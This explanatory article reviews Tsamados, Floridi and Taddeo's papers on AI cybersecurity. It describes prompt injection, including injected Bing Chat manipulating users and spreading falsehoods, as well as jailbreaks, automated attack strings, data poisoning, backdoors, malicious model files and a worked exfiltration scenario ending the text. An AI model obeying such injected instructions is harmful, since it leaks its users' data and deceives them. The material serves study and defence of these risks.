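# Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo on the cybersecurity crisis of artificial intelligence

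## The 2023 paper and Taddeo's work on AI and cybersecurity

*The Cybersecurity Crisis of Artificial Intelligence* is a short commentary by Andreas Tsamados, Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo on the security of large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. They released it as a preprint dated 25 September 2023, without waiting for a journal to publish it. They argued that people can attack these models with ordinary sentences, that nobody had a lasting fix, and that companies were still building the models into search engines, email and office software. They warned that this combination could produce a systemic cybersecurity crisis. The paper ends with seven recommendations for model providers, developers and policymakers.

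Floridi is a philosopher of information, and Taddeo has written on the ethics of cyber warfare since at least 2014. Tsamados came to the subject from a more technical side. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, Tsamados described in work for a master's degree that ended in 2020 how one operator could use two early language models, GPT-2 and Megatron-11b, to pose as many citizens on governments' public consultation websites. Tsamados then began a doctoral project on human control of AI in computer network operations, which include breaking into networks, defending them and attacking them. According to *Andreas Tsamados*, a profile page from the doctoral training partnership Grand Union DTP, the thesis tries out existing ideas about human control in that setting and proposes an approach in which people and AI systems work as a team.

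### The argument in four steps

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and then produces an answer one piece of text at a time. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo use the term "autoregressive large language model", or AR-LLM, where "autoregressive" means that the model picks each piece based on all the text before it, including the pieces it has just produced. The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers. Besides the user's question, it usually includes the instructions of the company that runs the application and any email, document or web page that the application has fetched.

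Criminals have long used natural language to deceive people, as in phishing emails that persuade someone to give up a password. Tsamados and colleagues first point out that natural language can now be used to attack machines too. A language model receives its instructions together with the material it is supposed to process and has trouble telling them apart, so it can end up following instructions written by an outsider. Some of the attacks they describe require real expertise, but the simplest require only typing and some patience.

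Second, they argue that the available fixes are "short-lived, reactive, and non-generalisable". When OpenAI updated ChatGPT to ignore one popular role-playing prompt, users got the same result from a near copy under a new name. This kind of fix blocks only a particular wording, so users can keep getting around it by rephrasing the prompt.

The third step concerns what the models can reach. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can get at it. A chatbot that can only talk has a small attack surface. Once a company connects the model to its inboxes, calendars and code, whoever steers the model can get at those too. The authors conclude that the organisation's attack surface becomes as wide as its use of the model.

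They then argue that because many organisations depend on the same few models, a weakness in one model exposes all the organisations that use it at once. They word the resulting crisis as a forecast, writing that the vulnerabilities "risk creating" one. They also add a caution that weakens the claim in their title. By their account, tricking a model was easy in 2023, but the catastrophic step of getting from there into an organisation's internal network unnoticed still took "the skills, knowledge, and resources of a sophisticated attacker".

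The security profession had not prepared for attacks on AI systems, despite plentiful research. Tsamados and colleagues count 1,075 preprints on adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make an AI system go wrong) by 2019, and almost 5,000 by July 2023. But practitioners saw few such attacks outside the laboratory and focused on other threats. When the European Union's cybersecurity agency listed AI among its seven top threats in 2022, it meant disinformation and deepfakes, and left out weaknesses in AI systems themselves. Tsamados and colleagues call this short-sighted. That seems a little harsh on people with limited budgets, who were reasonably defending against the attacks they saw. The criticism is stronger for the period after ChatGPT's release, when the number of exposed systems jumped and the earlier rarity of attacks was no longer a guide.

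### AI as a weapon

Five years before the commentary, Taddeo and Floridi wrote about a different danger, that of states using AI to fight one another online. Their 2018 comment in *Nature*, *Regulate Artificial Intelligence To Avert Cyber Arms Race*, opens with the damage that criminals and governments were already doing. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and in the published version Taddeo and Floridi put the number of such attacks in the United States at more than 4,000 a day in 2017, up from 1,000 a day two years earlier.

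They feared that AI could escalate cyber conflict. Since 2012 the United States had practised "active" cyber defence, which can mean breaking back into an attacker's computer to delete data or destroy the system. Doubt about who was responsible kept states from doing this freely, since attackers work through other people's machines and use common software. AI weakens this restraint because an algorithm can find the source of an attack and neutralise it before anyone has established who is behind it. This makes it possible to punish attackers and so deter them, but it also makes retaliation quick and easy. Opponents then respond more fiercely, and Taddeo and Floridi thought the cycle might ultimately end in a physical attack.

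They wanted governments to agree on "red lines", meaning which targets are off limits and what counts as a proportionate response. The EU's criteria for critical infrastructure, such as health systems, energy and water, could provide a starting list of forbidden targets. Friendly states should also hold mandatory sparring exercises before deploying any AI-based defence, and tell each other about fatal vulnerabilities. A third party "with teeth", such as the UN Security Council, should rule on breaches, which should lead to economic or political sanctions.

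The enforcement proposal looks the weakest. Taddeo and Floridi themselves report that talks in a UN group of experts broke down in 2017 over whether existing law on self-defence and armed conflict applies in cyberspace. The United States was on one side and Russia, China and Cuba were on the other, and all of them except Cuba hold a veto on the Security Council.

The law has advanced only a little since then. In 2021 the UN group did agree that the principles of international humanitarian law should govern cyber-attacks between states, which Taddeo (2022) noted with some relief in *Why we need philosophy and ethics of cyber warfare*. But Taddeo complained that there was still no clear threshold for a disproportionate attack and no way to assess damage to non-physical things. Taddeo also wrote that cyber-attacks had played little or no part in the destruction of Ukraine, because they disrupt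 more than they destroy and a state bent on destruction has better means. This observation is in some tension with the 2018 fear of escalation. Taddeo still thought cyber-attacks should be regulated, since a society that runs on digital systems can suffer badly from disruption alone.

AI has become far better at hacking. In 2018, Taddeo and Floridi could point to a 2016 contest in which seven AI systems probed one another for weaknesses and patched their own. The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help or a deliberately planted route in. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team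 was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

The test bears on the 2018 comment because the comment's remedies bind states, while the models tested came from a company. It also bears on the 2023 commentary. If an attacker can get the expertise from a model, it becomes easier to go from tricking a chatbot to taking over a network. How much easier depends on whether attackers can get such a model with its safeguards off, and on how well it does against active defenders.

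### AI as a defender

A year after the *Nature* comment, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi's *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* examined AI that protects networks. They accept that such AI can make a system more robust, so that it keeps behaving as expected when it receives bad input. It can also respond to attacks on its own and make a system more resilient, mainly by spotting anomalies early. But they worry that the defending AI can itself be attacked, and that a clever attacker will prefer to take control of it quietly rather than break it.

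They cite a study of an AI system for drug dosage, in which adding 8% of erroneous data changed the dosages of half the patients by 75.06%. In another study, researchers added images of stop signs bearing a special sticker to the training data and labelled them as speed limit signs. The trained model then classified any stop sign with that sticker as a speed limit sign. Hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present is called a backdoor. Neither system was a security product, so the case for security tools rests on analogy, but the analogy is close. An attacker could plant a backdoor in a threat detector so that it misses only the attack they plan to make.

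Taddeo and colleagues define trust as delegating a task with little or no control over how the other party performs it. Trust is sensible only if one can estimate from past behaviour how likely the other party is to do as expected, and if the risk of being wrong is tolerable. Past behaviour is not a sound basis for that estimate with AI in security, because a system with a dormant backdoor behaves as expected until it encounters the trigger. Testing cannot solve this problem, because there are far too many slightly altered inputs to try. Trust is therefore unwarranted, but tasks can still be delegated to AI if somebody keeps control of them, including the power to stop them. Taddeo and colleagues call this reliance.

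One can object that few people who write "trustworthy AI" into a policy mean "unsupervised AI". In its 2019 guidelines, which the authors mention as an example of the focus on trust, the European Commission itself asks for human oversight. The disagreement is therefore partly about terminology. But the authors were writing while standards bodies in the United States, China and Europe were drafting certification schemes, and they are right, whichever term is used, that a certificate based on tests before release is poor evidence about a system that someone may have tampered with or may tamper with later.

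They propose that standards require three things, the first of which is in-house development. Many attacks become easier when a developer trains models on rented cloud services, since a breach there can expose both the model and its training data. Suppliers to critical national infrastructure should therefore build their own models, and collect, check and store the data themselves.

The next measure is adversarial training, in which AI systems practise against each other so that the defending system faces attacks during training and adjusts to them. How well this works depends on how refined the attacking model is, so the authors want standards to specify a level of refinement instead of merely requiring adversarial training.

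The last and most unusual measure is for the provider to keep a clone of the deployed system in a controlled environment and run regular mock attacks on it. Round-the-clock monitoring compares the live system with the clone's baseline behaviour and raises an alarm when the two diverge by more than a set threshold. A threshold of zero would set off too many alarms for most operators to handle, but the authors think it could work for systems that meet the other two requirements.

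The clone inherits whatever was in the model when the provider copied it, including any backdoor, a limit that Taddeo and colleagues do not discuss. If both systems carry the same backdoor and receive the trigger, both will give the same wrong answer and the comparison will show no difference. The comparison is better suited to catching what happens to the live system after the copy is made, which leaves in-house development to keep backdoors out before then. Taddeo and colleagues concede that the full set of measures may be too expensive for ordinary commercial products, and insist on it only for national security and defence.

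Earlier in 2019, Taddeo discussed the ethics of using AI in cybersecurity in *Three Ethical Challenges of Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity*, a letter to the editor of the journal *Minds and Machines*.

### AI as a target

The 2023 commentary extends the 2019 paper's concern about AI security tools to any software that contains a language model. The two papers overlap in one of the commentary's examples, a tool that uses a language model to analyse suspicious files. An attacker who can give the model instructions through a file can stop it from flagging that file.

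The remedies do not carry over. Thousands of applications rent their model from OpenAI, and as Tsamados and colleagues observe in their 2023 paper, users of these applications cannot see how the provider has tested it. In-house development is not an option for such businesses. Comparing a live system with a clone is also difficult, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, so the two will repeatedly diverge even when neither has been attacked. Providers still use a form of adversarial training when they retrain their models against known tricks, but this is very close to the patching that Tsamados and colleagues regard as short-lived. This may explain why their own recommendations rely more on other measures, such as shared records of attacks, outside audits and isolating the model from critical systems.

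### Who is in control

The 2019 distinction between trust and reliance rests on the assumption that somebody can supervise the machine. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) question that assumption in *Human control of AI systems*. The article came out after the commentary, but the journal had received it in July 2023, so both are work from the same summer.

The paper criticizes supervisory control, in which a person plans a task, programs the machine to do it, watches, steps in when something goes wrong and learns from the result. It describes cases where this failed. After the US Army's Patriot missile system had fired on friendly forces, an investigation found missing training standards, unclear procedures and operators who often lost track of what was in the air. The longer a system works well, the less its operator watches and the more the operator's skills decay. When an operator cannot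 keep up, the usual response is more automation, which makes the problem worse.

*Human control of AI systems* sets out several ways in which foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, make matters worse. They handle too much data, too quickly, for a person to check. They are bad at detecting when a task is beyond their abilities. Their behaviour varies, so operators have no firm baseline for spotting anything abnormal. Operators who feel that the machine is in charge also tend to feel less responsible for what it does.

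The authors propose human–machine teaming as an alternative, in which people and AI systems adjust how they divide the work as they go. They set four requirements for it. Team members need a shared understanding of the task and of one another's abilities, and they need good channels for reporting problems. They must also be able to commit to a course of action, so that a departure from it stands out as a possible fault or attack. Over time, they should develop conventions that make them more predictable to one another.

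The proposal is attractive, but Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo acknowledge that the evidence for it is thin. They cite a review of 76 empirical studies of such teams, which found that researchers had worked mostly in laboratories, with simulations and computer games. They also accept that some tasks tolerate so little risk that AI should not be used for them, even under human control. They list a lack of reasoning and planning among the obstacles to teaming, but that premise is dated, since a model that breaks into a hardened network unaided can evidently plan.

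Their own commentary raises a harder problem. Teammates have to communicate, and a language model does so in natural language, which the commentary describes as a route of attack. If the model has followed an attacker's instructions in an email, the human is still reading that model's reports. The requirement of commitment helps, since it gives the human something to check the model's actions against, but somebody or something outside the conversation has to do the checking. That is close to the constant monitoring of the 2019 paper, and it suggests that teaming could only supplement supervision, not replace it.

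Taddeo has taken these questions furthest in defence. Taddeo led a 2021 paper proposing ethical principles for AI in national defence, and later wrote a book on AI in defence. By 2022 Taddeo also sat on the UK Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel, which helped to draw up the ministry's principles for using AI. Taddeo's public statements on hacking have become more urgent. In *AI e hacker*, Pulcini (2026) reported that Taddeo warned "we haven't seen anything yet" of attacks using AI, and called for a new approach to security and for global standards and governance. The Italian news agency Adnkronos published the piece on 6 August 2026, less than four months before the British test results came out.

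## How ordinary language can be used to attack a language model

Most software keeps commands separate from data, and attackers look for places where it fails to. In SQL injection, an old attack on databases, someone types a database command into a form field meant for a name, and the database runs it. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database treats whatever a visitor types only as a name.

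A language model has no such separation, because everything in the prompt reaches it as one stream of text. Applications label the parts, and providers train models to give some parts priority over others. But the model learns this priority from examples, and nothing in its design enforces it. A sentence in a fetched document can therefore act as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made the comparison with SQL injection in December 2025 and warned that there may never be an equally complete fix for language models.

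Tsamados and colleagues describe three types of attack, from easiest to hardest: prompt injection, automatically generated prompts and training data poisoning.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input so that the model follows the attacker instead of the application's owner or user. The attacker can type the instructions into the chat box (direct injection) or leave them in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email (indirect injection). Tsamados and colleagues mention instructions hidden in YouTube videos, which reached models summarising the transcripts. They also describe a demonstration web page that could make an organisation's ChatGPT account switch private code repositories to public.

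Their main source on the indirect form is *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the concept. The researchers built a mock chat application on OpenAI's models that could search, open web pages, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes. It could not reach any real website, and the researchers had prepared all the content themselves. In this setting, a planted email got the model to send the same instructions on to the user's contacts, which makes the text a kind of computer worm. Another injection survived a restart because the model had saved part of it in its notes. The model came back under the attacker's control when the user asked about the last conversation.

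Greshake and colleagues also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. A sidebar in Microsoft's browser let Bing Chat read whatever page the user had open, so the researchers hid instructions in pages stored on their own computers. Following these instructions, Bing Chat pressed a user who said they were a journalist to reveal their real name, advertised a fake gift card, and denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The instructions often gave only a goal, and the model worked out how to persuade the user. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a known trick, but it followed similar text when a web page contained it.

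Some attacks were less reliable. Attempts to stop Bing Chat from searching worked often but not consistently. Injections into GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, lost much of their effect inside larger programs. Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates for any of their attacks, because they found this hard to do for open-ended conversations, and reported only that their prompts often worked on the first attempt. Their tests show that indirect injection was possible in 2023 and took little skill, but not how often a real attacker would have succeeded.

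### Why jailbreaking is a different problem

The commentary's first example of prompt injection is "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a role-play in which the user asks the model to act as a character without rules. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, would call this a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to break its provider's rules. He reserves "prompt injection" for attacks on applications that mix a developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text. Tsamados and colleagues treat injection as the method and jailbreaking as the result, which was common usage in 2023.

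Jailbreaks and indirect injections call for different defences. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the harm usually lies in what the model writes. The provider can train the model to refuse, scan its answers for forbidden content and suspend the account. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the model may never write anything objectionable, since forwarding an email or changing a setting is normal for an assistant. A content filter is therefore little help, and suspending the account would punish the wrong person. The developer can instead limit what the model is able to do, though this does little to stop a user who only wants it to write something forbidden.

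The distinction also affects how serious a security problem DAN suggests. Reddit users easily got around ChatGPT's content rules, which is evidence that its refusals were unreliable, but weaker evidence that a stranger could take over a company's email assistant. The tests by Greshake and colleagues are much more relevant to that risk.

### Searching for attacks automatically

Inventing role-plays by hand takes patience. Zou and colleagues (2023) automated the search for attacks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program adds a string of characters to a forbidden request and repeatedly changes the string to make a compliant answer more likely. It uses the model's internal calculations to pick promising changes, so it needs a model whose inner workings are open to inspection. But the resulting strings also worked on closed models, including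 ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

These strings are mostly gibberish, so they fit oddly under the commentary's heading of natural language as a universal attack vector. Their strangeness also makes them easier for a filter to detect than a well-written story. The work made it possible to produce attacks at scale, because the attacker no longer depends on human creativity.

Tsamados and colleagues then make the much stronger claim that if a model has any chance of producing an unwanted output, some prompt of limited length will make that output almost certain. They present this as a quotation from Greshake and colleagues, but the sentence does not appear in the body of that paper, which only mentions recent theoretical work on what training can and cannot prevent. The matching theorem is in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023), which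 the commentary cites for a different point.

### Why rare behaviour can still be triggered

Wolf and colleagues assume that every sentence has a score for a given behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. They then write the model as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the model's probability distribution over text, P₋ is a badly behaved component and P₊ is a well-behaved one. The number α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. Safety training is meant to make α very small.

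A prompt changes the weights, because the model continues in the manner of whichever component fits the text so far. Suppose the attacker writes sentences that are typical of P₋, and that each one favours P₋ over P₊ by β nats on average. (A nat is a unit of evidence; one nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.) After n sentences, the odds of the bad component against the good one are roughly

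(α / (1 − α)) · e^(βn)

and they reach even odds when

n ≈ ln((1 − α) / α) / β

If β = 1 and the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million, the attacker needs about 14 sentences. If it starts at one in a billion, the attacker needs about 21. So when training makes the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only seven more sentences.

Near-certainty takes a few more sentences than even odds. The theorem guarantees that the model's average score will be within ε of the bad component's, or worse, after (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β sentences. With β = 1, α at one in a million and ε = 0.01, that is about 20 sentences. Generating 100 answers and releasing only the best-behaved one raises the number by fewer than five.

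Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B chat, a model from Meta. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. They then fed the copy's text to the original model, which began to behave badly after about three sentences. The model's default safety instructions delayed this by about one sentence. Across the behaviours they studied, β was between 5 and 20, so assuming β = 1 favours the defender. β was about five times smaller in a version of the model without safety training. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger once an attacker knows what it looks like.

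The theorem needs stronger assumptions than the commentary's sentence, which requires only that the bad behaviour have a non-zero probability. The theorem would not apply to a training method that removed the behaviour entirely, but language models give almost any string some tiny probability. The more demanding assumptions are that the model contains a bad component that stays bad whatever the prompt, and that this component remains clearly distinguishable from the good one as the text gets longer. A non-zero probability alone does not guarantee either.

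The theorem also covers only the model itself. A provider can cap the length of prompts, block suspicious ones or check answers before releasing them, and the proof does not cover most of these safeguards. The theorem also fits jailbreaks better than injections, because Wolf and colleagues score sentences as good or bad in themselves. A command to forward an email is harmless if it comes from the user but a breach if it comes from a web page.

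### Poisoning the training data

Data poisoning, the hardest attack on the commentary's list, happens before anyone uses the model. An attacker plants material in training data so that the trained model misbehaves, as with the doctored stop signs in the 2019 paper. Tsamados and colleagues point out that popular training sets draw on sites like Reddit and Stack Overflow, where anybody can post. One planted text could affect several models for a long time.

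Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo find it alarming that researchers could poison popular datasets for $60. The figure comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Carlini and colleagues (2023). Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. If an address's owner lets it lapse, someone else can buy it and change what later users receive. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of either of two such datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 items.

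But both are collections of captioned images, not the text that language models mainly learn from, and the price covers getting material into the dataset, not making the attack work. Carlini and colleagues also described a way to poison text, by editing Wikipedia just before someone takes a snapshot of it for training. The commentary's claim that poisoning gives an attacker "remote access control over a model" is also too strong. Poisoning can give a model a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off, but the attacker still has to get the trigger to the model and can only make it do what the application allows.

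Later work has made the threat look more serious. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents could put a backdoor into models of very different sizes. The largest had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The study's main backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and today's leading models are far larger, so it remains unclear how well the result carries over to them or to more dangerous behaviour.

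### How well models resist injection now

The commentary's complaint that fixes are "short-lived, reactive, and non-generalisable" is easier to test now than in 2023, because researchers now measure how often attacks succeed. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To win, they usually had to make the model do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, they had to make an assistant that was meant to look for urgent emails mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

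Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Some attack strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models.

Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would know less but could try more than once. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would reach one half after about 140 tries. Successes in the competition kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, so participants had not run out of ideas when it ended.

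Models have become much more resistant since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.79% resistance rate against indirect injection, compared with 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Resistance to direct attempts to override the developer's instructions reached 99.99%. OpenAI credits adversarial training against an attacking program called GPT-Red. In 2019, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi wanted security standards to require something quite similar.

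Anthropic likewise found that Claude Opus 5's largest safety gains as an agent were in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on the model while it acted as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a Gray Swan test that allows 15 attempts, attackers' success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

I would not conclude much from the zero. Even if the 129 scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, no successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Dziemian and colleagues also note that newer attacks, tailored to particular defences, have easily beaten defences with a previously reported attack success rate of zero. The developers' own tests have a related weakness, because somebody with a new technique might do better than the attacks they use. OpenAI's internal injection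 tests use GPT-Red, the approach it also trains against, and Anthropic has tested its browser extension against a program that combines techniques already known to work.

Still, "reactive" no longer describes the best practice, since developers now search for attacks before release instead of waiting for Reddit users to find them. "Non-generalisable" also looks too strong. When OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks, half of the fixed prompts came from an attacking program it had not used in training, and Astra still refused at high rates. It is harder to say whether the gains are short-lived, because the newest models have been out for only a few months. The gains don't guarantee security either. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

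Many applications also run on older or cheaper models, which are more vulnerable. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes several such models, found that 19.6% of attacked runs ended in a compromise, as judged by a language model, or 15.4% by a simpler automatic check. Attacks also made the models worse at their tasks, with GPT-4o-mini's completion score dropping from 77.5% to 62.6%. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, in simulated office work such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, while the models' developers have an interest in not finding them.

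### Attacks outside the laboratory

The commentary's best-known real case is VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files. Tsamados and colleagues write that attackers compromised its language-model version within 24 hours of release, but their only source is a Twitter post. Such a post can show that the tool gave a wrong answer about a file, but it is poor evidence that anyone's defences failed, particularly since a security team would rarely rely on one tool.

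A better-documented case came in 2025, when the security company Check Point found malware containing a message to any AI system that might analyse it. The injection failed on the models Check Point tested, but it showed that malware writers had started trying what the commentary predicted.

Google's scan of public web pages found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. A count of planted instructions does not show how many models read or followed them.

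Tests of finished products could help fill this gap. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times since 2025 and added a three-week public bug bounty, which pays people for successful attacks. The bounty covers agents inside the software that companies ship, so participants have to get past the surrounding safeguards as well as the model.

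## How distribution and fast adoption spread the weakness

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo feared that the way models reach their users could spread a weakness beyond a single company. A chatbot that follows a stranger's instructions is mostly a problem for the company that runs it. But many applications run on the same closed model, many developers download open models from strangers, and companies connect both kinds to systems that security teams used to keep apart.

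### Renting a closed model

Most companies cannot afford to build or run the best models, so they rent one they cannot inspect. Any flaw the provider misses passes to every application built on the model, which Tsamados and colleagues call an opaque "single point of failure".

Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo give little weight to an advantage of central control. When a provider releases a more resistant model, every application that switches to it benefits, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

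Customers also depend on the provider to protect whatever they send it. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. They put unique web addresses and bait passwords in the prompts, then watched for anyone using them. Outsiders opened the addresses and tried the passwords. Dragos reported evidence that providers had been broken into and that marketplaces reselling access to models had looked at customers' prompts without authorisation. The secrets were fake, so nobody lost anything, but an ordinary customer could not have noticed the leak.

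### What the impossibility result covers

To secure a closed model, a provider has to check prompts, curate the training data and fine-tune the model with human feedback. Tsamados and colleagues write that research has shown that meeting all these requirements is "mathematically impossible". They cite *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022), which makes a weaker claim about a different problem.

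El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that protecting training against poisoning and privacy leaks must greatly reduce accuracy. A model learns by repeatedly averaging the corrections computed from its training examples. If attackers wrote some of the examples, training requires a kind of average that a few bad contributions cannot distort. Statisticians have proved limits on how accurate such averages can be. The achievable accuracy falls as the number of parameters grows and as honest contributors differ more from one another. Large language models have very many parameters and learn from text by widely differing contributors.

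El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe the statistical limits as a "compelling case", but for one step in it they argue, without proving, that training a large model securely is very unlikely to be easier than computing a secure average. The limits also do not settle whether a provider can filter prompts or restrict what an application does. Still, they invited the stronger reading with their title, and they refer to "our impossibility theorems" in their conclusion.

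One of them later proved a sharper result for two much simpler kinds of model, linear and logistic regression. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, considers a model with D parameters that learns from H honest examples and P poisoned ones. Even if the training program uses one of two standard robust averages, an attacker can make training settle on a model of the attacker's choice once

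D ≥ 169 · H² / P²

If there is one poisoned example for every hundred honest ones, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters. With so many parameters, each honest example pushes the model in a nearly random direction, so honest examples largely cancel out, but the attacker can make all the poisoned ones push in the same direction. The proof assumes that honest examples are spread evenly in every direction and that the attacker can design poisoned examples freely. Hoang extends the idea only informally to neural networks, which include language models.

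Based on their survey, El-Mhamdi and colleagues called for a moratorium on the large-scale deployment and commercialisation of large AI models, and wanted regulators to presume that a model breaks the law until its developer shows otherwise. Tsamados and colleagues adopted the claim that securing these models is impossible, but did not call for a moratorium. Their seven recommendations for securing the models would be an odd response if that claim were true, and fit much better with a trade-off between security and accuracy.

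### Downloading an open model

A developer can test a downloaded model but may not find a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Tsamados and colleagues write that such backdoors are not rare, and give the example of a model on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. By their account, mentioning "mango pudding" to this model lets an attacker run malicious commands remotely.

Han, the model's creator, announces all this on the description page for *sleeper-agent*. Han writes that the model "cannot resist its favourite snack, the mango pudding", and that naming the snack triggers a sleeper agent. An attacker would be unlikely to reveal the trigger, so this looks like a demonstration or a joke. The remote commands are also doubtful. Hugging Face's scan of Han's model file found only four imported components, all ordinary ones for loading a model. Any backdoor is therefore probably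 in the model's parameters, where it can change only what the model writes. That text would run as a command only if the user's application executed it. The example shows that people can share backdoored models, but not that attackers often do.

The commentary's other concern about open models is better founded. A model file consists mostly of numbers, but many developers save it in Pickle, a format that stores instructions for rebuilding the model. A computer that loads the file carries out those instructions, which can import and call functions from elsewhere on the computer. Normally these functions put the numbers back in order, but a malicious file can call one that runs system commands, so the attacker's code runs before anyone uses the model.

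Tsamados and colleagues write that about 85% of 148,000 public models used PyTorch, a popular programming framework whose default format was Pickle. Their source, *Paws in the Pickle Jar*, a 2023 analysis by the security software company Splunk, gives 83.5%. That was a share of files, and the count left out Safetensors, a safer format that already existed. Splunk found Pickle-based files in 89,354 repositories, or about 60% of the 148,000, a total that also included datasets. It estimated that under 1% of the files were risky and found no strong evidence that anyone was exploiting the format maliciously.

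*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that others were still appearing a year later. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that some malicious models steal passwords or give the attacker a remote connection.

The format problem is shrinking because, unlike prompt injection, it has a clean solution. A Safetensors file contains a short description followed by raw numbers, with nothing to execute. Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). Kellas and colleagues found Pickle models in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *DITTO* that the share was 9.3% among popular repositories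 created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second study left out older repositories, which people still download, so actual use has fallen less than these figures suggest.

PyTorch also now blocks unapproved functions by default when it loads a Pickle file, but this breaks some harmless models. The block would have rejected at least one model in 15.4% of the Pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled, and some library maintainers switch it off to keep their users happy.

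Scanning has similar problems. In tests by Qin and colleagues, the scanner Hugging Face uses raised false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless files. Attackers can also package code so that scanners miss it but PyTorch still loads it. Qin and colleagues built a scanner that caught every malicious file in their own benchmark and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones. Their data on popular models are reassuring, because they classed as harmless all 21 of the recent files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe".

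Safer formats do nothing about a backdoor in the parameters themselves. A poisoned model saved as Safetensors is still poisoned.

### Giving the model access

Segmentation means dividing a network into parts so that an intruder who breaks into one cannot reach everything. An AI assistant is useful largely because it crosses these divisions. Tsamados and colleagues criticize providers for testing language models in live systems, where the models had privileged access to confidential data, other applications and the web.

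Suppose an employee of a construction firm asks an assistant every morning to summarise new email. A hidden instruction could get a confidential bid out of the firm in four steps:

1. An outsider sends an email containing hidden instructions. The assistant has permission to read mail from anyone, so the instructions enter its prompt.
2. The instructions tell the assistant to find the firm's latest bid. It has permission to search every file the employee can open, so it finds the bid.
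3. The instructions tell it to show a picture from a web address that includes the bid price. It has permission to load pictures from outside the firm, so it requests that address and the attacker's server records the price.
4. The assistant has permission to do all this without asking, so the employee sees only a summary of the morning's mail.

Each permission is reasonable by itself. If the assistant had been unable to read outsiders' mail, search the files or contact anyone outside the firm, the price would not have leaked.

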